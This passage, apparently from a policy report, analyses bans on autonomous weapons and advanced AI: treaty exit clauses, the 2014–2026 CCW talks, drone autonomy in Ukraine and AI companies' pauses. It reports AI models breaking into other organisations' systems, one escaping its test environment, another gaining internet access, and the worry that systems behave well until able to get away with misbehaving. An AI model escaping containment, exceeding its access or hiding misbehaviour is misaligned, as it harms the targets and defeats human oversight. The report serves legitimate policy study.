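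Arms control treaties can define what they ban by its intended use, but that solution is probably not available for advanced AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals only if someone means to use them as weapons, so factories can still make chlorine. Human Rights Watch recommends similar wording to protect civilian robotics. For AI, this would work against deliberate misuse, such as training a model to design a nerve agent, but it would not prevent loss of control, because the developers in forecasts of that outcome have good intentions.

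S. 2938 combines the three approaches. It defines advanced systems by compute, superintelligence by its abilities, and the incidents it covers partly by conduct, including "scheming behavior". This resembles the two-tier approach to weapons, with a simple, crude measure for deciding which developers must submit to testing and a more careful judgment for deciding what to prohibit. The compute measure would still miss a model like DeepSeek-V3.

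### How would a ban end?

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies how states might relax an international limit on training compute. Such a limit is an indirect way to prevent dangerous systems. Once researchers know how to make large models safe, the limit does harm for no benefit, so the agreement needs a way to end. A ban on dangerous abilities might not need one. Finke thinks such a ban is possible, and gives the example of AI that can copy itself without human help, but nobody has yet defined these abilities precisely enough to stop companies from evading the rules.

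He looked at eight international agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave early. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, which makes sense because nobody expects anthrax to become safe. Most supporters of a limit on AI hope AI will become safe, so they can't copy the convention's lack of an end date.

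Finke judged possible conditions by four standards. He gave the most weight to whether a condition tracks the actual risk, followed by how much freedom it leaves states, how easily they could verify it, and whether it has a good precedent. These are his qualitative judgments.

| Condition | Tracks the risk | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
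| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed term is the simplest way to end a ban. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years, with an option to extend it. But AI might still be unsafe when the term ends, and companies that expected the limit to expire could spend those years preparing to exceed it.

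A withdrawal clause protects a state whose circumstances change. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty that limited missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal. For AI, the change Finke mainly has in mind is a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the members. He suggests four months' notice, roughly the time that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He would leave the clause out if every country capable of frontier AI joined.

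Of the possible conditions for ending a ban, progress on safety tracks the risk best, and it is close to the "broad scientific consensus" in the superintelligence statement. A council of experts could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. If governments instead asked the council for the probability of catastrophe over the next 25 years, they might disagree with its answer or care more about unemployment than extinction, and a government that could not overrule the council might never sign.

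Specific tests can also mislead. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, has a more basic objection to the superintelligence statement. He argues that nobody can show that superintelligence is safe without building it. If he is right, the statement's condition can never be met while the prohibition lasts, so a ban that looks temporary would be permanent. The alternative is to let a company or government build superintelligence to test it, which would give the builder a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. A global project under joint supervision might be more acceptable, but Finke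 points out that it would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with its own members.

Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers don't have to go straight to superintelligence. Finke expects states to raise the compute limit in small steps, so researchers could study each slightly stronger generation before the next is built. This answers Ball only if weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones, and they may not be, because a system might behave well until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

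Another possibility is mathematical proof. Finke discusses a plan by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms that a trained model has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements before anyone uses them. Many developers consider this unachievable for powerful models.

The most persuasive reply is that if, as Ball says, the only way to find out whether superintelligence is safe is to build it, the first company to try will be experimenting on everybody. Ball's objection then counts at least as strongly against building superintelligence as against the ban. But the ban still wouldn't be conditional, as the statement claims, because nobody could show that superintelligence is safe without breaking the ban. Aguirre, who wants the way to superintelligence closed, can accept that, but supporters who signed because they expected to see the technology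 one day may not.

Sanders and Casar avoid the problem for superintelligence by making that ban permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it. Their pause on advanced AI would end when the new department had issued safety rules, so a government could end the pause by issuing weak rules or prolong it by taking years to write them. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

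Sanders had used a stricter termination clause in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates" it. The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement in support.

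An exit clause also has to specify what happens if the parties cannot agree. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted to resume development could therefore refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Under the superintelligence statement, disagreement would keep the prohibition in place, because lifting it requires a broad consensus. The CCW also works by consensus, but autonomous weapons remain legal while governments disagree.

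Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic in his November essay. These promises let each company decide when its work has become too dangerous to continue. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports.

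## How quickly does the chance to agree a ban close?

Supporters of both kinds of ban fear that governments will take too long to agree on wording. In 2012 Human Rights Watch asked states to ban killer robots "before it's too late". In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked them to agree on binding rules "before it is too late" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). If both warnings were right, the chance to agree a ban stayed open for at least fourteen years.

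### Signs that the chance has passed

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to bans. Governments can easily give up a technology before companies sell it or armies plan around it, but at that stage nobody can point to a victim. The dilemma is worse for treaties, because a government that has come to value a weapon can refuse to sign or, in some forums, block an agreement among the others.

A preemptive ban therefore has to be agreed when the danger is already believable but the interests opposed to a ban are still weak. Blinding lasers were at this stage in 1995, when companies had built prototypes but no army had used them in combat.

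The chance to agree a ban is probably closing if the governments whose consent matters most start voting against talks they once supported, or if each new draft omits something the last one contained. Even then, a government may have changed its mind for reasons unrelated to the technology, and may change it back. A missed deadline doesn't show that the chance has passed, since campaigners choose the deadlines. The arrival of the technology doesn't show it either, because states banned antipersonnel mines after laying millions of them.

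A treaty among willing states may still be possible long after the main producers have stopped considering a ban.

### The UN talks, 2014 to 2025

The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. From 2014 to 2016 they held informal meetings on autonomous weapons every spring, and in December 2016 they created the expert group. The UN cancelled a session planned for August 2017 because member states had not paid their dues, and the group first met that November. By 2019 it had produced eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

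CCW members review the whole convention every five years. At the December 2021 Review Conference, many states wanted to open negotiations on a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those that objected, and the members agreed only to have the experts meet for another ten days in 2022.

In November 2023 the states gave the experts a more specific task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states that disagreed about a treaty could all accept this wording. The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

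Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote but cannot make them binding. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted for it, but voted against a similar one two years later. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that called for negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, which says it would support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a calculated ambiguity.

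The number of states in favour has therefore hardly changed in three years. The American reversal might be a sign that the chance is closing, but it followed a change of president and may reflect the Trump administration's view of treaties more than the growing value of the weapons. A later administration's vote would help to show which explanation is right.

### The agreed elements of September 2026

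The expert group finished its report in Geneva on the night of 4 September 2026. Its members agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. They described it as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without the human operator taking part.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. On that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, the sensor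 that finds a target may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. He expects questions like this to return in any negotiation.

The experts also agreed that the law requires human control and judgment, and they included restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cutting provisions that most states supported. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law, including human rights.

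Dropping design and development from the rules matters most for a preemptive ban, because rules on use alone would apply only once an army had the weapon.

By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. But Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that India and Turkey also preferred guidelines to a treaty. The United States had formally asked at least six governments to support its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the Americans were seeking consensus. Another source told her that the window for an agreement was narrowing.

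### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to open negotiations. The table compares their positions with the result. Most of the positions come from The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

| Who | What they wanted | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Negotiations on a binding protocol that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others | One year |
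| Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest | One year |
| The chair of the talks | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding | Not reported |
| United States | Talks towards a non-binding agreement | Five years |
| Russia | No binding rules, judging by its earlier positions | No public proposal beforehand |
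| **Result** | Work on an instrument that may or may not be binding | Two years |

The United States and Russia argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. An army that sends a machine to attack civilians breaks that law just as it would by sending soldiers. Governments can also revise guidelines more easily than a treaty as the technology changes, and guidelines that the main producers accept might influence more weapons than a treaty they reject.

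The Red Cross replies that existing law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of these weapons. Commanders have to judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians, and they can't do this well if they don't know what the weapon will attack. The American proposal would leave this gap open for at least five years, and the guidelines that followed would not be binding.

Russia objected to letting the European Union, an observer, speak at the conference's opening session, so states never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week. According to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, talks lasted through the last night, and states then told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Rauf said that Russia had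 insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had also objected to the word "negotiate", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

In 2028 the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", according to the Turkish news site Anews. She acknowledged that the result fell short of what UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted. In 2023 he and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

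Campaigners were much less satisfied. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, warned that regulation would become much harder if the weapons spread without rules, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

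The new mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023, because the experts must now work on an instrument, not just its elements. The United States accepted a shorter timetable than it had proposed and did not get a commitment to a non-binding text. These concessions are evidence that a treaty with the main producers is still possible. The weaker wording suggests that any such treaty would require little of them.

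Even if the talks succeed, a ban probably won't take effect for years. The ban on blinding lasers came into force almost three years after states adopted it. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at the same speed, it would take effect in 2031, seventeen years after the talks began.

### Agreements that went faster

Governments have sometimes moved much faster. The table shows the time from the start of formal negotiations, or from the conference that launched the process, until states agreed on a text.

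| Agreement | Start | Text agreed | Time | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | None in the end |
| Ottawa Treaty on antipersonnel mines | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
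| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | None yet | Over 12 years so far | Not applicable |

The Montreal Protocol limited ozone-destroying chemicals such as CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had identified the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. Negotiators gave poorer countries ten more years to comply and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was usually the better choice. The first version required rich countries only to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and members could later vote to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

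Governments negotiated the landmine ban outside the CCW. CCW members finished a review of their rules on mines in May 1996 without agreeing to a ban. That October Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted one, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return and sign a treaty by December 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could settle any dispute by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and left when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

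Norway copied this method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs don't explode until someone picks them up. In November 2006, a few months after Israel used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, CCW members again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. Forty-six of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and they did. Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hope to repeat this Oslo process.

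In both weapons cases the organisers set a deadline, admitted mainly governments that already accepted the goal, and no longer needed Russia or the United States to agree. The ozone negotiators couldn't leave out the main producers, so they had to give them reasons to join.

None of these agreements was preemptive, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons was meant to be in 2012. Mines and cluster bombs had injured people for decades, and scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer while companies were selling the chemicals. The negotiations were short partly because the evidence had already built up over a long time. The ban on blinding lasers, which was preemptive, took nine years from the first Swedish and Swiss proposal.

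### The cost of leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now follow Canada's and Norway's example and move the talks elsewhere. Rauf thinks this depends on whether the next two years produce anything meaningful and whether enough governments are willing to move. Supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots had suggested before the conference, according to Anews.

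States have adopted arms treaties by vote instead of consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. In 2017 a UN conference that could decide by vote completed a treaty banning nuclear weapons after a few weeks of meetings, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

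A treaty negotiated outside the CCW usually goes ahead without the main military powers. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and China has not committed itself. A treaty without them would mostly restrain armies that are less likely to build the most advanced systems. Negotiating elsewhere could also weaken the CCW. After the Oslo process produced a stricter convention on cluster munitions, the CCW kept working on its own, less strict protocol, with American support. That effort collapsed in 2011, partly because many states that had joined the stricter convention thought a weaker agreement would undermine it.

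Supporters reply that waiting for everyone to agree lets the least willing government decide what the text contains. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule against progress. Supporters also hope the stigma of a ban would affect governments that don't join a separate treaty.

The effect of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would depend largely on whether Britain, France and Germany joined. They have advanced arms industries, and in November they wanted negotiations without promising a binding result. If they joined, the treaty would cover several serious producers even without the United States and Russia. Otherwise, it might gather more than a hundred signatures but affect few of the weapons that worry campaigners.

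### The calendar for advanced AI

AI campaigners have set much shorter deadlines. The pause letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause for at least six months, which they could have done without a treaty. Its fallback was a government moratorium, but governments could hardly have organised an international one before the six months ended that September. They did not hold their first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, until November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there about the risks of frontier AI, but it didn't commit any of them to a pause.

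The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. They had not reached one by the end of November 2026, so the campaign will almost certainly miss that deadline.

The Red Lines deadline of fifteen months wasn't absurd, since Axworthy had given governments about fourteen to agree on a landmine treaty and sign it. But Axworthy was a foreign minister who could invite other governments to a conference, campaigners had been working for a mine ban since 1992, and negotiators knew what a mine was. The Red Lines signatories had no host government and no draft text, and they had left the choice of red lines to the negotiators. A deadline can speed up governments that already agree on what they want, but it helps much less when they still have to decide.

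The urgency comes from forecasts that AI research could soon be automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Both dates come from people at companies trying to build such systems, who know the technology well but also have reasons to sound confident. Many outsiders expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. That forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI, and companies could automate much of their research long before it is met.

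AI systems may be designing their successors around the time the CCW's experts recommend a legal form for rules on autonomous weapons, if Clark is right. But if the median expert forecast for AI is right, governments could spend as long on AI as they have on autonomous weapons and still finish in the 2040s.

### Are UN talks too slow for AI?

The United Nations has produced some agreements quickly, so the weapons talks don't show that it can't deal with advanced AI in time, although many people draw that conclusion. The Montreal Protocol came out of the UN Environment Programme, and the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty within a week of a veto. The CCW's record is evidence about forums that need consensus, and even there the consensus rule doesn't explain everything, since states banned blinding lasers under it.

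The rule delays an agreement when a powerful state doesn't want one. Changing the forum removes that state's veto but doesn't make it willing to sign, and this is a bigger problem for AI than for landmines. The countries that joined the mine treaty cleared minefields and destroyed stockpiles even though the United States stayed out. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so a treaty on training large models that left out both countries would cover very few of those companies. Other countries have some influence, because one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But they would have to use that influence against their most important ally or largest trading partner.

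The same fact supports a more hopeful reply. If only two governments have to agree, the United States and China could settle the main terms between themselves and invite other countries afterwards, without first getting 128 governments to agree. The CCW's failures are weak evidence about whether the two could reach a deal, because the strongest opposition there came from the United States and Russia, while China abstained in the October vote.

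The best precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed it in Moscow in less than two weeks, and it came into force that October. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so keeping the group small had not been enough to get an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders. The governments also left out underground tests, because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

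An agreement on AI might have to begin in the same way, with whatever each side can check from outside. Satellites can detect very large data centres, for example, but not the models that companies train inside them. Such an agreement could leave out the most dangerous part, and the superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

Governments can agree more easily on promises that don't need to be verified. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything he was known to want, so we can learn little from the statement about whether their countries could agree to stop training more powerful models.

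A bilateral agreement also has to work when other countries stay out. France and China refused to sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was still worth having, because the two largest testing programmes had moved underground and far less fallout reached people. A limit on AI might work less well if the danger is loss of control, because one developer outside the agreement could cause it.

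## What happens to a ban once the technology is in use?

While CCW members discussed autonomous weapons, armies began to use drones that can do part of a pilot's work. In the same years, AI companies turned frontier models into products that bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. A government that adopted a ban now would have to take these technologies away from people who already rely on them, which supporters of a preemptive ban had wanted to avoid.

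### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by the UN experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The experts wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating convoys. They said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and dives at its target.

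The experts documented that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, but they did not show that any of the drones had attacked in an autonomous mode, or that anyone had died in such an attack. Many newspapers then reported that a drone had killed people on its own, though the experts had not written that. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's ability to recognise targets with machine learning, but its chief executive said in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not pick and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

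An investigator can identify a Kargu-2 from its wreckage, but the wreckage doesn't show whether a person triggered the strike. The answer would be in the drone's software or its operator's records, and neither is public.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, and both armies jam the signal. A drone often loses its link in the last few hundred metres, as it descends towards a target that a jammer protects. Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it.

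Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could then send one or two drones at a target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates, not results from a controlled test, and people who make or fly the drones have reasons to praise them. But the technology was no longer experimental. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

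Terminal guidance does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person still selects the target. There is much less evidence that drones in Ukraine select their own targets. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without a human operator on a small scale, but no independent observer has confirmed this. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. The service described the drone's computer but did not document how often a V2U had attacked this way.

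Independent experts also disagree. Kmentt saw only "early examples" in Ukraine and Gaza at the start of 2025, and thought widespread adoption was still to come. A year later, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons were causing casualties in Ukraine every day, but he gave no cases. He may still be right, since armies have little reason to publish such details. Outsiders can document that drones now often finish an attack by themselves, and that several manufacturers and armies say their drones can do more.

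Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Jamming therefore made autonomy attractive but not the only choice, and a rule that kept a person in charge of selecting targets would still have allowed much of what both armies did.

### How use weakens a ban

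If Bondar's figures are roughly right, an army that gave up terminal guidance would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits, and more pilots to fly them. A two-tier treaty would probably allow terminal guidance, but commanders who have come to depend on it will hesitate to rule out the next improvement. Blanchard also points out that an autonomous weapon can work where a signal cannot reach, make up for a shortage of frontline soldiers and, if it is cheap, be replaced easily. These advantages were only forecasts when governments weighed them in 2014, but a government at war now weighs them against its own casualties.

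Governments that are not at war also fear giving a rival an advantage. According to Kmentt, some Western states are frustrated by the slow talks but wary of rules that their competitors might ignore. He calls this shortsighted because the draft rules would prohibit only weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. A state that waits for everyone to join is therefore accepting that it or its enemies may have weapons it believes are illegal. He also doubts that a weapon beyond human control offers much military advantage. His argument is strong for a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict, but weaker for an accurate one that chooses which tanks to attack, because armies would want that weapon and might be able to use it lawfully.

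This fear can undo even a ban that has worked for years. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the Ottawa Treaty on antipersonnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. These countries still accepted that mines injure civilians, but they no longer thought they could safely do without them next to a neighbour that had them.

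Producers' interests have also grown since 2020, when Aguirre thought them negligible. Human Rights Watch had already noted in 2018 that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain were funding weapons with less and less human control, and that more states had acquired armed drones, which it regarded as precursors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defence contractors that invest heavily in AI and have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. Such companies could lose contracts under a strict treaty, so they may have a motive to oppose one, but neither source shows that a company has changed a government's vote.

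Software updates can blur the line between old weapons and new ones once they are in use. A drone with terminal guidance tracks the vehicle its pilot has chosen. An update might let it find that vehicle again after smoke has hidden it, and another might let it attack a similar vehicle nearby if the first has gone. The drone would then be selecting targets with the same camera, computer and explosive as before. Anderson and Waxman predicted this kind of gradual change, and a ban would have to distinguish one version of the drone's software from the next.

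### When use strengthens the case for a ban

Armies had depended on landmines for decades when governments banned them. The campaign succeeded largely because the harm was visible. By the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians, and its surgeons could describe the amputations. The Red Cross also challenged the claim that armies needed mines. In a 1996 study of their use in past wars, it concluded that their limited military value did not justify the harm, and serving and retired officers from many countries endorsed the study. Cluster munitions followed a similar course. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, the UN estimated that up to a million unexploded bomblets lay in the south of the country, and Norway began its treaty process within months.

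In both cases, the victims were often farmers and children, the injuries continued long after the fighting, and nobody doubted what had caused them. Autonomous drones differ in all three respects. Most of their known or suspected victims are soldiers in an active war, who might well have been killed by a piloted drone instead. Investigators also can't tell from the wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target, as the Libyan case showed. Public anger about autonomous weapons may therefore depend on an attack so obviously mistaken that no human pilot would have made it, or on leaked records that prove what happened.

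The harm from AI systems has been easier to trace. Since July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that these disclosures have increased pressure on the industry to slow down. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in the same period. But the damage was small compared with that of landmines, and the public learned of much of it from the companies themselves. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed its model's May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September.

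### The same pressures on AI companies

For AI companies, the pressure against a ban would come from lost revenue rather than the battlefield. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Since late 2025, it has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* calculates that this is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of the year. At the third-quarter pace, it is about six. Anthropic owes the money whatever happens to its business. One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. A company with these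 commitments can manage a short delay, but a long one would be much harder.

Customers depend on AI but not much on any one supplier. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Chinese companies sell capable models for much less, and on Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models processed over half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. A company that stopped releasing models while others continued would probably lose customers within months, whereas if every company stopped, customers would keep the products they already had. This dependence is therefore a stronger argument against pausing alone than against a general pause.

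Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest on record. According to Yeni Şafak, the prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* observes that the value of such companies depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this one may overstate how much Anthropic fears falling behind. But it also commits the company in a way that an essay doesn't, because investors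 can sue over false statements.

Companies can also influence the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told his followers that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams reports that the bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since promised to lobby for stronger rules, and Bullock said he would be happy if Amodei did so.

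The rivalry between the United States and China has the same effect on AI companies that Russia's mines had on its neighbours. Amodei has given it as a reason for rejecting a pause, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger in the ways that matter, because China would struggle to push the frontier forward by itself. He also thinks the United States could slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips. If he is right, the rivalry is a weaker reason against a pause than Amodei suggests. People also disagree about whether anyone can win such a race.

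In AI too, the line between existing and new technology is becoming harder to draw. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have been easy to define when people wrote all the code. Its drafters would now have to decide when AI has gone from helping with the research to doing it, while the companies that would have to comply get faster each month by moving towards that point.

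### What the companies did in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while others went ahead. Development continued as before, but Anthropic had given up the clearest promise of restraint in the industry before any incident had tested it, and for the same reason that Kmentt heard from governments.

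Anthropic nevertheless held back a model, Mythos, from February to June. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later claim that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped or postponed work between August and November.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
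|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Existing products |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and in-house use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained internet access | Existing products; security tests by AI agents |
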